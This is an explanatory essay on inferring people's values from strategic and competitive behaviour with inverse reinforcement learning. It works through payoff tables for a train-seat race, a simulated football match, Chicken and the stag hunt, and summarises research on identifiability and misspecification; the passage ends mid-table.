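# Inferring values from strategic and competitive human behaviour

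## How a learner reads wants from behaviour, and what rivals change

A value learner is a system that works out what people want by watching what they do, and acts on the result. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or act, and searches for behaviour that earns the most reward. IRL instead starts from a record of behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would serve well.

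For decades, economists have used the jobs workers take to infer what those workers want, and the treatments doctors choose to infer how those doctors weigh risk. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that the economists' standard model of such choices is mathematically the same as a common form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

Both traditions began with the case of a single person making choices that no one else reacts to. In markets, elections and wars, people often respond to what others do or might do, and the same act can come from fear, need or a real wish to beat someone.

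### One commuter

Ana takes the 7.10 train to work. She is on the platform at 6.50 nine mornings in ten, although arriving at 7.05 would be early enough. What can a learner infer from this about what she wants?

A learner watching Ana has a record of her situations and acts, and rough information about how acts lead to situations (if she arrives at 6.50, she waits twenty minutes). It also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how her wants turn into acts. The simplest model assumes she always does what is best for her. A more common one allows for noise by making the probability of an act rise exponentially with its value to her, so she mostly does what suits her but sometimes slips. Under the noisy model, odds of nine to one on arriving early mean that it is worth about 2.2 units more to her than arriving late (2.2 is the natural logarithm of 9, and the amount of noise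 in her choices sets the size of the unit).

The resulting number doesn't reveal Ana's reason. She may dread missing the train, like the coffee kiosk, be glad to get out of a noisy house, or want a seat. Ng and Russell (2000), who first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this degeneracy: a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. If the learner assumes that Ana chooses perfectly, even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because every action is then equally good. Ng and Russell's rule of thumb was to pick, among the rewards that fit, the one that makes the observed behaviour most clearly better than the alternatives. A computer can find that reward efficiently, but it may not be Ana's.

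The noisy model rules out the zero reward, but it still leaves a whole family standing. Take any reward function that fits Ana, choose a number Φ for each situation she can be in, and form

new reward = old reward + Φ(present situation) − γ × Φ(next situation, on average),

where γ is her discount, a number a little below 1 by which she marks down each later step. Her behaviour stays exactly the same. Suppose Φ is 5 on the platform and 0 everywhere else. The new reward charges her for walking to the platform and pays the charge back, with interest, once she gets there. Over the morning the changes cancel, and the learner cannot tell Ana from somebody who loves platforms and hates the walk.

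As Kang explains, Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 for economists' models, and Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 for IRL, that this family accounts for all the ambiguity. Both results assume that the behavioural model is right and that the learner knows the discount and how acts lead to situations. Under these assumptions, the learner can tell from behaviour how much better one act is than another once all their consequences are counted, but not how much of that advantage the person wants for itself (a terminal goal) and how much she wants for what it leads to (an instrumental goal). Economists usually close this gap by fixing the reward of one act in advance. With Ana, they might set the reward for staying at home to zero in every situation. The analyst has to choose this number because no amount of behavioural data can determine it.

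### A second passenger

Now suppose the 7.10 arrives with one free seat, and Ben wants it too. Whoever reached the platform first gets it, and if they came at the same time, chance decides. The seat is worth 4 to each of them, and the lost sleep subtracts 1. This is a game in the technical sense, meaning that each player's result also depends on what the others do. In a game played once, a player's reward, the number that measures their result, is called a payoff. In each cell below, Ana's payoff comes first and Ben's second.

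| | Ben comes early | Ben comes late |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana comes early** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Ana comes late** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

If both come early, each has an even chance of a seat worth 4 and loses 1 in sleep, for an average payoff of 1. If both come late, each has the same chance and loses no sleep, for an average payoff of 2. Both would prefer to come late together, but that arrangement is unstable because either could then get 3 by coming early instead. Both coming early is the only arrangement in which neither can gain by changing their own plan alone. A set of strategies with that property is called a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, who described it in 1950.

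Ana gives up sleep every morning to stand on a cold platform partly because of Ben. A learner that has never heard of Ben would probably conclude that she likes it there. Assuming that she does what is best for her would be enough if she were the only agent, but with two agents, what is best for Ana can depend on what she expects Ben to do. Although going early is her better choice whatever Ben does in this small game, in most games the best choice depends on the opponent. Researchers usually handle this by assuming a Nash equilibrium, in which everyone's expectations are correct and everyone responds well to them. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring rewards from recorded social behaviour, instead treats each agent's belief about the others as a separate component, with equilibrium as one of several possible choices of belief.

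A lone agent's optimal plans are all worth the same to it, but Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) point out in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a game may have several equilibria that differ in value to the players. The feasible set, their term for the payoffs that would make the observed strategies an equilibrium, is very large in games like Chicken and the stag hunt.

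A reward that perfectly explains how someone acts against one opponent can still give the wrong forecast when the opponent changes. If Ben comes early every day, Ana's behaviour is evidence only about the left-hand column of the table, where she compares 1 with 0. The learner never sees what she would do if Ben slept in, and watching more mornings of the same kind doesn't help. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove this for a setting where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it, such as a ranger patrol and a poacher. In some of these games, a learner that watches the follower respond to only one fixed strategy cannot guarantee, with better than even odds, that the plan it then makes for the leader will come within a certain distance of the best one, no matter how many observations it has.

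A Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is played over many steps, and the players' combined actions at each step decide the next situation, as each pass and tackle in football decides where the ball and the players are next. A zero-sum game is one in which one side's gain equals the other's loss. Ana and Ben's game is not zero-sum, because they can both lose sleep. If rising early did not lower their payoffs, every cell of their table would add up to 4, and subtracting 2 from each payoff would make every cell add up to zero without changing anyone's choices. Any contest for a fixed prize is equivalent to a zero-sum game in this way, provided that competing does not itself lower the players' payoffs.

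### Rivalry as a means and as an end

Nothing so far requires Ana to care about Ben. She gets up early because he might, and his standing on the journey gives her no pleasure. This is strategic rivalry: acting against others because of what they do or may do, without wanting their loss for itself. Intrinsic rivalry is wanting others to have less, or to rank below oneself, for its own sake. A simple formula covers both:

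utility = own gain − k × the other's gain.

The number k is the rivalry weight. At k = 0, Ana is indifferent to Ben. At k = 1, she would give up anything worth less than 4 to her to deprive him of something worth 4 to him. A negative k means she is kind to him. The formula is crude, since no single k describes somebody who cares only about finishing ahead, not the margin, but it is good enough to show where the difficulty lies.

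With k in the table, if Ben comes late, Ana gets 3 by coming early and 2 − 2k by coming late. If Ben comes early, she gets 1 − k by coming early and −3k by coming late. In both cases, coming early is better for her by 1 + 2k. Ana therefore turns up at 6.50 whether she is indifferent to Ben or wants him to stand all the way to the city. If she chooses without error, we can't tell which is true from any record of these mornings.

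A change in the circumstances might distinguish the indifferent Ana (k = 0) from the Ana with k = 1. Let v be what the seat is worth to her and c the burden of starting early. The advantage of coming early is (v/2)(1 + k) − c, whatever Ben does. If v is 4 and c rises from 1 to 3, the indifferent Ana stays in bed and the Ana with k = 1 still comes. But this works only if the learner already knows what a seat is worth to her. Because v and k appear only as the product v(1 + k), an Ana who values the seat at 4 and has k = 1 behaves exactly like an Ana who values it at 8 and doesn't mind Ben at all. To distinguish them, the learner has to find out what she would give for a seat that nobody else wants. Where the prize is fixed and c is 0, k has no effect on behaviour.

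### Gain, safety and rank

Long before IRL, Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) named three principal causes of quarrel in chapter 13: competition, diffidence (distrust) and glory. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence for safety, and glory for reputation. This is still a useful way to sort motives. On the platform, gain is wanting the seat, safety is getting up because Ben might, and glory, or rank, is wanting Ben to see who got it. Gain and safety both go with k = 0. Rank would fit a positive k, but only imperfectly, because Hobbes's proud man mostly wants others to value him as highly as he values himself, and some of what looks like glory is deterrence, since he punishes one person's contempt partly as an example to the rest.

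Hobbes also saw how different motives can look alike from outside. Some people, he writes, take pleasure in conquest and carry it further than their security requires. Others "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but they expand too, because they could not survive for long by standing only on the defensive. A few people with a positive k are enough to make everyone else behave as if they had one. In chapter 11, *Of the Difference of Manners*, he ascribes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power", and says a man seeks more because he cannot otherwise be sure of keeping the means to live well that he already has. He says the cause is "not always" a desire for more delight, so for some people it may be. The same reasoning applies when states arm out of fear.

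Hobbes also infers beliefs from behaviour. He asks a man who doubts the theory to consider what opinion he must have of his neighbours and servants, given that he arms himself for a journey, locks his doors at night and locks his chests even at home. Hobbes infers a belief from these precautions, and adds that neither he nor the man is accusing human nature. A careless value learner would also infer that the man wants to keep things from his family.

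Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *A Dissertation On the Origin and Foundation of the Inequality of Mankind* (1755), thought that Hobbes had taken that step himself. He complained that philosophers who looked for natural man "described the social man", and that Hobbes had included in self-preservation many passions that society produces. In Rousseau's view, people without possessions or dependence have little to fight over, because a man driven from one tree goes to the next. Rousseau also credited people with a natural reluctance to see others suffer, which is a negative k in the terms used here.

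Rousseau's evidence is thin, since he proposes to begin by "laying facts aside" and calls his state of nature hypothetical. His objection still stands, because it separates two errors that are easy to confuse. The first is to infer a rivalrous wish from an act that circumstances may have forced on a person who has no such wish. A learner that understands the circumstances can correct for this. The second is to treat a rivalrous wish as a fact about human beings when circumstances may have created it over years. A learner can make this second error even if it is right to report a positive k for the person in front of it.

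### A wrong picture of the person's options

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, are interested in IRL because a capable system might use it to learn human values. They worry about misspecification, which occurs when the learner's model of the person or her situation is wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some misspecification is unavoidable, since a complete account of how human preferences produce human behaviour would answer most of the questions in psychology. It therefore matters whether a slightly wrong model leads the learner to infer a slightly wrong reward or a badly wrong one.

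A learner can misread a person's wants badly if it is wrong about which options she knew of. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one she noticed. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, fuller packet beside it concludes that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. The paper also simulates this error in small grid worlds. A simulated person picked the best route she knew of, and a robot inferred her reward from that choice while assuming she had a different list of routes. Across five kinds of mismatch the median loss was zero, so most such mistakes did no harm, but some were very harmful. The worst came when the best route was missing from the person's list and each list also held routes that the other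 lacked. In the extreme, the robot's estimate moved towards the opposite of the truth.

Rivals often produce this kind of mismatch. Ana chooses only the row of the table, and Ben's choice determines which cell in that row they get. A learner that ignores Ben's choice treats all four outcomes as available to Ana. When she ends up with the outcome worth 1, although another was worth 2 to each of them, it wrongly infers that she cares little for sleep or a great deal about denying Ben the seat.

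Checking the learner's predictions will not necessarily expose the error. While Ben keeps coming early, the theory that Ana loves cold platforms predicts her behaviour about as well as the truth does. The theory fails when circumstances change, and a system that acts on what it has learned changes them. For example, it might reserve Ana a seat but still wake her at six. The learner also cannot simply infer the behavioural model along with the reward. Skalse and Abate report a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that a learner which fits both at once and prefers simple explanations will always have degenerate solutions available, meaning pairs of model and reward that match the person's behaviour but misrepresent what the person wants.

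## A simulated football match read with and without the opponent

A learner that ignores Ben will misread Ana, but the platform example doesn't show what happens when someone acts on the misreading. Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example*, tested this with simulated matches between players guided by two different sets of inferred rewards. A year earlier, the same researchers had presented one of the first methods for multi-agent IRL, which infers the rewards of several agents who respond to one another. Single-agent IRL is simpler and can use the same record of play. If it did as well, they wrote, there would be no point in putting more effort into multi-agent IRL.

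### The match

The pitch is a grid of four rows and five columns, with squares numbered 1 to 20 from the top left. Player A scores by carrying the ball into square 6 or 11, in the middle of the left edge. Player B scores in square 10 or 15, in the middle of the right edge. On each turn, both players simultaneously move one square or stand still. If they land on the same square, the ball changes hands with probability 0.6. Twenty positions for A, twenty for B and two possible holders of the ball make 800 situations. A goal for one player counts as an equal loss for the other. The discount factor is 0.9 per turn, so a goal ten turns away is worth about a third of a goal now.

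A second version adds shooting. The player with the ball can shoot from anywhere, and its chance of scoring depends only on its position, falling from 1 on the goal squares to 0.7 on the squares beside them and eventually to 0 in the far corners.

The learner has to infer where the goals are and how good the shots are, but it has each player's complete strategy, meaning the probability of every action in each of the 800 situations. A real spectator would need to watch for a very long time to learn that much.

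### B as part of the pitch

Single-agent IRL has no place for an opponent, so it treats B as part of the environment, like a slope or a strong wind. B's habits help to determine where the ball goes next, and the learner also averages them into A's reward:

A's reward for an act is the average of the rewards A would get for it against each act B might choose, weighted by how often B chooses that act.

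Suppose that running at the goal is worth 1 to A when the way is open and 0 when B blocks it, and that B blocks three times in four. The learner estimates that running is worth 0.25, as it would if B made no difference and running were always worth 0.25. The two accounts agree as long as B keeps blocking at the same rate. If B starts blocking every time, running is worth 0 on the first account but still 0.25 on the second.

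Knowing that B exists isn't enough to solve this. Bergerault and colleagues give a formula for noisy players in which a player's choices against one fixed strategy depend only on its rewards averaged over that strategy. A learner can recover even that average only up to an added constant. A multi-agent learner that used only A's choices could also recover only an average. It can do better by treating B's choices as further evidence about A's rewards, but only if it knows how the two players' rewards are related. In a zero-sum game, B's rewards are A's with the sign reversed.

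### Both players as evidence

The multi-agent method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rewards that is chosen before any play is observed. Lin and colleagues use a Gaussian prior (a bell curve over many quantities at once). Its mean, μ, is a best guess at every reward, and its covariance, Σ, describes how uncertain the guess is and which rewards are expected to rise and fall together.

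Next comes the behavioural model. The method assumes that each player uses a minimax strategy, one that makes its worst possible result as good as it can be. In a zero-sum game, a pair of such strategies is also a Nash equilibrium. To write this as something a computer can check, let V(s) be the total discounted reward A can expect from situation s if both players keep to their observed strategies. Let Q(s, a, b) be what A can expect if A does a and B does b this once, and both then go back to their strategies. In every situation:

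- the average of Q(s, a, b) over B's strategy is at most V(s), for every act a open to A;
- the average of Q(s, a, b) over A's strategy is at least V(s), for every act b open to B.

The first condition means that A cannot gain by switching to any single action, and the second means that B cannot hurt A more by switching. Single-agent IRL uses only the first condition, after averaging over B's actions. The learner knows both strategies, so V and Q are weighted sums of the unknown rewards and each condition is a linear inequality. Any reward function that satisfies both conditions could explain the play.

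From these the method picks the reward function r that the prior makes most probable, by minimising

½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ).

This is a squared distance from the guess, weighted more heavily where the prior was more confident. The whole problem is a convex quadratic program. The function to minimise is shaped like a bowl and the permitted region has flat sides, so there is a single lowest point, which standard software can find.

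### The single-agent player hardly scores

For the shooting version, Lin and colleagues gave both methods the same priors, with three guesses about the goals. Under the weak guess, A gains 0.8 points whenever it has the ball and loses 0.8 whenever B has it. Under the middle guess, A gains a point for having the ball on any of the four squares along the left edge, loses a point when B has it along the right edge, and gains half a point for any shot it takes. The strong guess narrows each edge to the two correct squares. One player then planned with the single-agent rewards and the other with the multi-agent rewards, and they played 5,000 games in each setting. The table gives the multi-agent player's share of the games that had a winner.

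| Guess about the goals | Ball never changes hands | Changes hands with probability 0.6 | Always changes hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Middle | 77% | 63% | 62% |
| Strong | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Equally good players would each win about half, so the multi-agent rewards were better in every setting. The middle row is odd because a better guess should help, yet the single-agent player won more than a third of some decided sets with the middle guess and none with the strong one. Lin and colleagues don't explain this.

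This table leaves out draws. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, counted them in similar matches with a newer multi-agent method. The single-agent player again won no games except with the middle guess. But with the weak and strong guesses, its opponent won only about a quarter of all games, or half when the ball never changed hands, and the rest were draws. A score of 100 per cent in this table therefore probably means that the single-agent player couldn't score, not that it lost every match.

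The 2014 comparison offers three possible reasons for the gap. Single-agent IRL assumes that everyone else is passive. It also handles mixed strategies badly, and good play often requires these strategies, in which a player chooses among actions at random. Finally, it captures information about the equilibrium only where that information is reflected in how the ball moves. The experiments don't show how much each of these contributes to the gap.

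### How much the prior did

*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games* (2014), a longer companion paper by Lin, Beling and Cogill, used a harder test than beating another learner. Players with learned rewards faced one that had the true rewards, for 10,000 games in each setting. The paper combined the three guesses with two kinds of covariance. One treats the rewards as unrelated. The other links them using two facts about football: the chance of scoring from a shot depends only on where the shooter stands, and in any one situation all actions other than shooting earn the same reward.

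In the table, "error" is the typical difference between the learned and true chances of scoring from each square. "Wins" is the learner's share of decided games when the ball changes hands with probability 0.4.

| Guess about the goals | Unrelated rewards: error | Unrelated rewards: wins | Linked rewards: error | Linked rewards: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.45 | 0% | 0.07 | 50% |
| Middle | 0.22 | 38% | 0.04 | 50% |
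| Strong | 0.21 | 38% | 0.03 | 49% |

A player that acted at random won 23 per cent, so with the weakest prior the multi-agent method produced a player worse than random, despite having complete knowledge of both strategies. With linked rewards, even the weak prior produced a player that matched one with the true rewards.

The links matter so much because they reduce the number of rewards to infer. With 800 situations, six acts for the player with the ball and five for the other, there are 24,000 rewards. If the two facts about football held exactly, there would be at most 840: one for each situation, and one for each player's shot from each of the twenty squares. Someone who already understands football has to supply these links. Both methods had them in the shooting comparison, so the comparison was fair, but the multi-agent method's advantage seems to depend on them. When the 2018 experiment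 gave both methods the weakest prior, neither player won a game against the other.

Some of the missing information is not in the observed play. If the ball changes hands with probability only 0.2, a player dribbling towards the goal gets there at least 41 per cent of the time, by a rough calculation in the companion paper. The player therefore never shoots from squares where a shot has a 30 or 10 per cent chance of scoring. The learner can infer that those shots are worse than dribbling but not how much worse, so its estimates for them stay close to the prior.

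*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method that also assumes a zero-sum game but allows for imperfect players. It faces the same shortage. In a game played once, with m actions for one player and n for the other, equilibrium play gives m + n − 2 equations for m × n unknown payoffs. With six actions each, that is 10 equations for 36 unknowns. Liao and colleagues address this by assuming that the payoffs are weighted sums of a few known features. They prove that the weights are identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine them uniquely, exactly when there are as many independent equations as weights.

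### The cost of assuming a zero-sum game

Researchers have a good technical reason to assume that a game is zero-sum. Freihaut and Ramponi show that this assumption can make rewards identifiable up to a constant, much as in the single-agent case, if the game is also symmetric and each reward is the sum of one part that depends on the player's own action and another that depends on the opponent's.

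The drawback is that the learner cannot discover that the assumption is false. The 2014 method infers only A's rewards and takes B's to be the same values with the signs reversed. No record of play can rule this out, because a reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities whatever the players do. The program therefore always has a solution, even if the two players are cooperating.

Ana and Ben both come early every morning. A zero-sum account fits their behaviour perfectly: coming early alone is worth 2, coming late alone is worth −2, and everything else is worth 0. On this account they gain nothing by both sleeping in, but in their real payoff table, both sleeping in is worth 1 more to each of them than both coming early. An assistant that relied on the zero-sum account would never suggest that they stay in bed and toss a coin for the seat, because no outcome of a zero-sum game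 is better for both players than another.

The account would be right if Ana and Ben had different values. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out that any two-person game becomes zero-sum if each player cares about their own payoff minus the other's, which here means that both have a rivalry weight k of 1. The table for the platform then gives 3 to whoever comes early alone, −3 to the other, and 0 to both in the remaining cells. Apart from its scale, this is the table that the zero-sum learner found. Assuming a zero-sum game when there is no fixed prize can therefore amount to assuming that both players are spiteful.

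Hargreaves Heap and Seven are mainly interested in a third kind of person, who has ordinary wants but believes that the world is zero-sum. Such a person might use maximin everywhere, choosing the option with the best worst case. The paper constructs games in which two maximin players each earn more than two players at a Nash equilibrium would, so people like this won't necessarily do badly where both sides can gain, and they may never learn better or disappear. A learner may therefore still have them in its data, and it could easily mistake their caution for hostility.

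### Foes without a fixed total

The 2018 method drops the zero-sum condition. It gives A and B separate lists of rewards and assumes only that they are foes, meaning that they are in an adversarial equilibrium. This is a Nash equilibrium where neither player would be worse off if the other switched strategies. Ana and Ben meet this condition. When both come early, Ana gets 1, and she would get 3 if Ben slept in. Two people carrying a table don't meet it, because each would be worse off if the other let go. The paper's example is a pair of power suppliers who compete in a local market but are unlikely to drive each other out.

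In the simulated match, the weaker assumption did little harm when the prior was good. With linked rewards and the strong prior, the new method's player won 25.3 per cent of games against a player with the true rewards, lost 24.8 per cent and drew the rest. It also did much better than a method that breaks the game into a separate problem for each player. But because the match was zero-sum, it could not test whether the method would detect interests that the two sides share.

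The analyst still has to specify that the players are opponents. Lin and colleagues have methods for other cases, including players who cooperate to get the largest joint total, and the analyst must choose among them. They write that an observer cannot infer from the players' actions which kind of equilibrium the players are following.

Separate lists also don't show how much A minds B's success. In this match, a rivalry weight of 1 only doubles A's rewards. Doubling them leaves every inequality true, because each inequality compares a weighted sum of one player's rewards with zero.

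### Why a fixed prize hides spite and kindness

Let P be the size of a fixed prize and x the part that one player gets, so that the other gets P − x. Putting this into the formula from the previous section, own gain minus k times the other's gain, produces

x − k(P − x) = (1 + k)x − kP.

The last term is the same however the contest ends, so it can't influence any choice. The first is x multiplied by 1 + k, which is positive for anyone with k above −1. All these people rank the outcomes in the same order. They rank gambles in the same order too, because multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant never changes which of two averages is larger. With a prize of 10, the utilities are:

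| | Gets 10 | Gets 5 | Gets 0 | 60% chance of 10, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild altruist (k = −0.5) | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 8 |
| Indifferent (k = 0) | 10 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Spiteful (k = 1) | 10 | 0 | −10 | 2 |

The altruist doesn't much mind losing and the spiteful player hates it, but all three players prefer more of the prize to less, and all three would take the gamble over a certain 5. If they choose without error, they play identically against any opponent, and more data of the same kind will not separate them. (Imperfect players are a partial exception, since someone with more at stake may make fewer mistakes.) The learner can rule out only a k below −1, which would describe a player who cares more about the other side's gains than their own and would willingly score own goals.

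The three behave differently once the total can change. Only the altruist would give up 1 so that the other person gains 3, and only the spiteful player would give up 1 to make the other person lose 3. In *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, Levine accordingly used games without a fixed total to estimate how altruism and spite vary across people, with a formula that is also linear in a player's own income and the opponent's. One of these games was the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a division and the other can refuse it, leaving both with nothing.

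The same reasoning appears in experimental economics. In *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, Rey Biel (2005) notes that concerns about who gets what should not affect play when the total is fixed, provided that people care more about their own payoffs than about other people's. He had 80 students without economics training play ten games that each divided £12 between two players. About 80 per cent of their choices matched the Nash equilibrium. A similar earlier experiment found only 35 per cent in games where the total varied, but Rey Biel also used simpler numbers and asked about beliefs differently, so the fixed total may not fully explain the difference.

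In a follow-up, *Equilibrium Play and Best Response in Sequential Constant Sum Games*, one player moved first and the other replied. The pairs reached the equilibrium 91.5 per cent of the time, and including an even split of £6 each in the game made no difference. Any differences in kindness among these students barely affected how they played.

Dictator games, in which one person divides a fixed sum and the other has no say, don't fit this pattern. Under the formula, anyone with k above −1 should keep everything and anyone below −1 should give everything away, yet a substantial share of people give away part of the money. They seem to care about how even the division is, which no single k can express. The second movers in the follow-up faced a very similar choice, the main difference being that the other player had already moved. They had three ways to divide £12 and chose the one best for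 themselves 94 per cent of the time. A learner trained only on these contests would have had little evidence that anyone would share.

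## Chicken and the stag hunt, where one outcome fits many games

In the football match, the analyst told the learner that the two players were opponents. A learner that watches strangers has to infer even this from their behaviour. Inverse game theory usually starts with the inverse Nash problem, which is to find payoffs that would make people's given strategies a Nash equilibrium. Far too many payoffs meet this condition to identify the ones people actually have.

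### Two inequalities for eight payoffs

Go back to the platform, where there are four possible outcomes and each gives Ana and Ben a payoff, so the learner has eight unknown numbers. It sees both of them come early every morning and assumes an equilibrium. Writing Ana's act first, it can conclude that:

- Ana's payoff at (early, early) is at least her payoff at (late, early);
- Ben's payoff at (early, early) is at least his payoff at (early, late).

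It learns only these inequalities, which compare the observed outcome only with outcomes that one person could have reached by switching alone. They leave four of the eight payoffs unconstrained, including what both would get from sleeping in. If Ana and Ben had ten acts each, there would be 200 payoffs, and a single observed outcome would give 18 inequalities about 20 of them.

The feasible payoff set consists of all the payoffs that satisfy the inequalities. It always includes zero payoffs for everyone in every outcome, along with less obvious wrong answers. A platform table filled with random numbers would have a one in four chance of fitting what Ana and Ben do.

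More outcomes would help, but only up to a point. Each inequality compares two of Ana's acts while Ben's act stays the same, so we can add to her payoffs any amount that depends only on what Ben does, and every equilibrium survives. Take the original table, add 2 to Ana's payoff whenever Ben comes early, and do the same for Ben:

| | Ben comes early | Ben comes late |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana comes early** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
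| **Ana comes late** | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |

In this table, Ana and Ben like early mornings and don't get in each other's way. In the original table, they are stuck in a race that both would prefer to call off. The two games have the same equilibria, so a learner that relies on equilibrium play cannot tell them apart.

### One learner for each player

Many multi-agent methods guess some rewards, compute an equilibrium for them, compare it with the observed play and adjust the guess. This is slow, and if the game has several equilibria, the computer may find a different one from the one people are playing. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid computing equilibria at all. Their method takes the players one at a time:

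1. If the game has several steps, estimate everyone's strategy from the record.
2. Pick one player and hold all the others to their observed strategies.
3. Run an ordinary single-agent IRL method on what remains, and keep the reward it finds.
4. Do the same for each of the other players.

Single-agent IRL treated B this way in the football match, except that here B gets the same treatment in turn. Step 3 has a condition that rules out the zero reward. A plan that is best for the learned reward must earn within some small ε of what the observed behaviour earned, whichever reward in the permitted class is the true one.

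Given that condition, Fu and colleagues prove that the observed play is nearly an equilibrium for the learned rewards, so no player could gain more than ε by switching. They prove a stronger result for one-shot games. If the original play was an exact equilibrium and N players plan with the learned rewards, the resulting play is within 2Nε of an equilibrium for the true rewards.

Fu and colleagues also tried the method on Keep-Away, a many-step game in which one player heads for a landmark and an adversary tries to push it away. With the learned rewards, neither player could have gained more than about 0.07 on average by switching strategy, compared with 41 for players who moved at random. They judge this roughly as good as the alternatives. But the player heading for the landmark scored about −6.5, against −3.8 in the original play. The scores varied a lot between runs, so I wouldn't lean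 heavily on the gap, though I would expect it if the players had settled near a different equilibrium.

The weakness of the method comes from step 2. Once the others' acts are fixed, the learned reward can't depend on them.

### A driver who seems to like giving way

Fu and colleagues demonstrate the problem with the game of Chicken. Two drivers, here Ana and Ben again, approach the same junction, and each can swerve or go straight. Going straight while the other swerves earns a little, and if both go straight they crash. (The paper's printed table of true payoffs seems to put the second driver's number first. This one puts Ana's first.)

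| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Ana goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of the other, so there are two equilibria without randomness, and the drivers disagree about which is better. The researchers showed their method one of them, in which Ana swerves and Ben goes straight. It returned these rewards:

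| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana swerves** | 0.255, −0.233 | 0.255, 0.267 |
| **Ana goes straight** | −0.245, −0.233 | −0.245, 0.267 |

The observed outcome, at the top right, is an equilibrium here because each player would lose 0.5 by switching alone. Ana's payoff would drop from 0.255 to −0.245 if she went straight, and Ben's would drop from 0.267 to −0.233 if he swerved.

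But the top right is now also the best outcome in the table for both of them. As Fu and colleagues point out, the method has turned a game of conflict into a cooperative one. Ana swerves because she is afraid of a crash, and she would much rather Ben gave way, but the method infers that she likes swerving.

The mistake shows up when the opponent changes. Against a driver who always swerves, the real Ana goes straight, but the inferred Ana still gives way. The real Ben swerves if he expects the other car to keep coming, because −1 is better than −10, but the inferred Ben prefers going straight whatever the other driver does. Ben's case is more dangerous, because a driving assistant that used his inferred rewards would take him into a crash if the other car kept coming.

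Fu and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, player-agnostic rationality, which requires that against every possible opponent, the best result available under the learned reward be close to the best available under the true reward. They suggest learning from a record of the same person playing different opponents, and Bergerault and colleagues have since built a method that chooses the opposing strategies for this purpose. The other way to meet the standard is to leave less to infer. In Fu and colleagues' simulated auctions, each bidder's reward had a single unknown number, and their method recovered it well.

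If the learner knew the payoffs in advance, it could use this one outcome to put an upper limit on Ana's spite. With a rivalry weight of k, swerving is worth −1 − k to Ana and crashing is worth −10 + 10k, so she swerves only if k is below 9/11, or about 0.82. At k = 1, she would choose to crash, because Ben's loss would make up for her own. On the platform, by contrast, Ana came early at both k = 0 and k = 1. The learner can't set this limit if it also has to infer how bad a crash would be for Ana, because a large enough loss would make her swerve even if she were very spiteful.

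The learner would know more about the structure of the game if it also saw the other equilibrium. Suppose a traffic light sends Ana first half the time and Ben first the other half. The learner then has four inequalities, which imply that for each driver, going straight is at least as good as yielding when the other yields, and yielding is at least as good as going straight when the other goes straight. A reward that doesn't depend on what the other driver does could fit this record only if both drivers were indifferent between their two acts.

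Nash equilibrium, however, assumes that players choose independently, and two drivers who independently went straight half the time would crash in a quarter of their meetings. To explain orderly driving, the learner needs a correlated equilibrium, in which players follow a shared signal and no player gains by disobeying it. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, fitted a model of this kind to simulated Chicken-like games and to traffic at simulated junctions. They compared it with a model in which each driver responds, with some error, to the other's last move, and found trade-offs in how easy the models were to interpret, how much computing they needed and how much of the behaviour they could express.

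### A hunt that needs trust, or doesn't

Rousseau described hunters who must all keep to their posts to catch a deer, and a hunter who runs off when a hare passes. Game theorists turned this into the stag hunt. In the version that Freihaut and Ramponi use for their calculations, two hunters get 3 each if both hunt the stag, 1 each if both chase hares, and nothing if they do different things. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium. So is chasing hares together, because a hunter who expects the other to chase hares does better by chasing them too. Somebody who chases hares may therefore prefer the stag but not trust the other hunter to help catch it.

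Suppose the learner sees both hunt the stag. Two inequalities remain:

- the first hunter gets at least as much from (stag, stag) as from (hare, stag);
- the second hunter gets at least as much from (stag, stag) as from (stag, hare).

Freihaut and Ramponi give two games that satisfy both. The table sets them beside the original, under the names "safe" and "dangerous".

| | Original hunt | Safe hunt | Dangerous hunt |
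|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hunt the stag** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Stag, hare** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| **Hare, stag** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| **Both chase hares** | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

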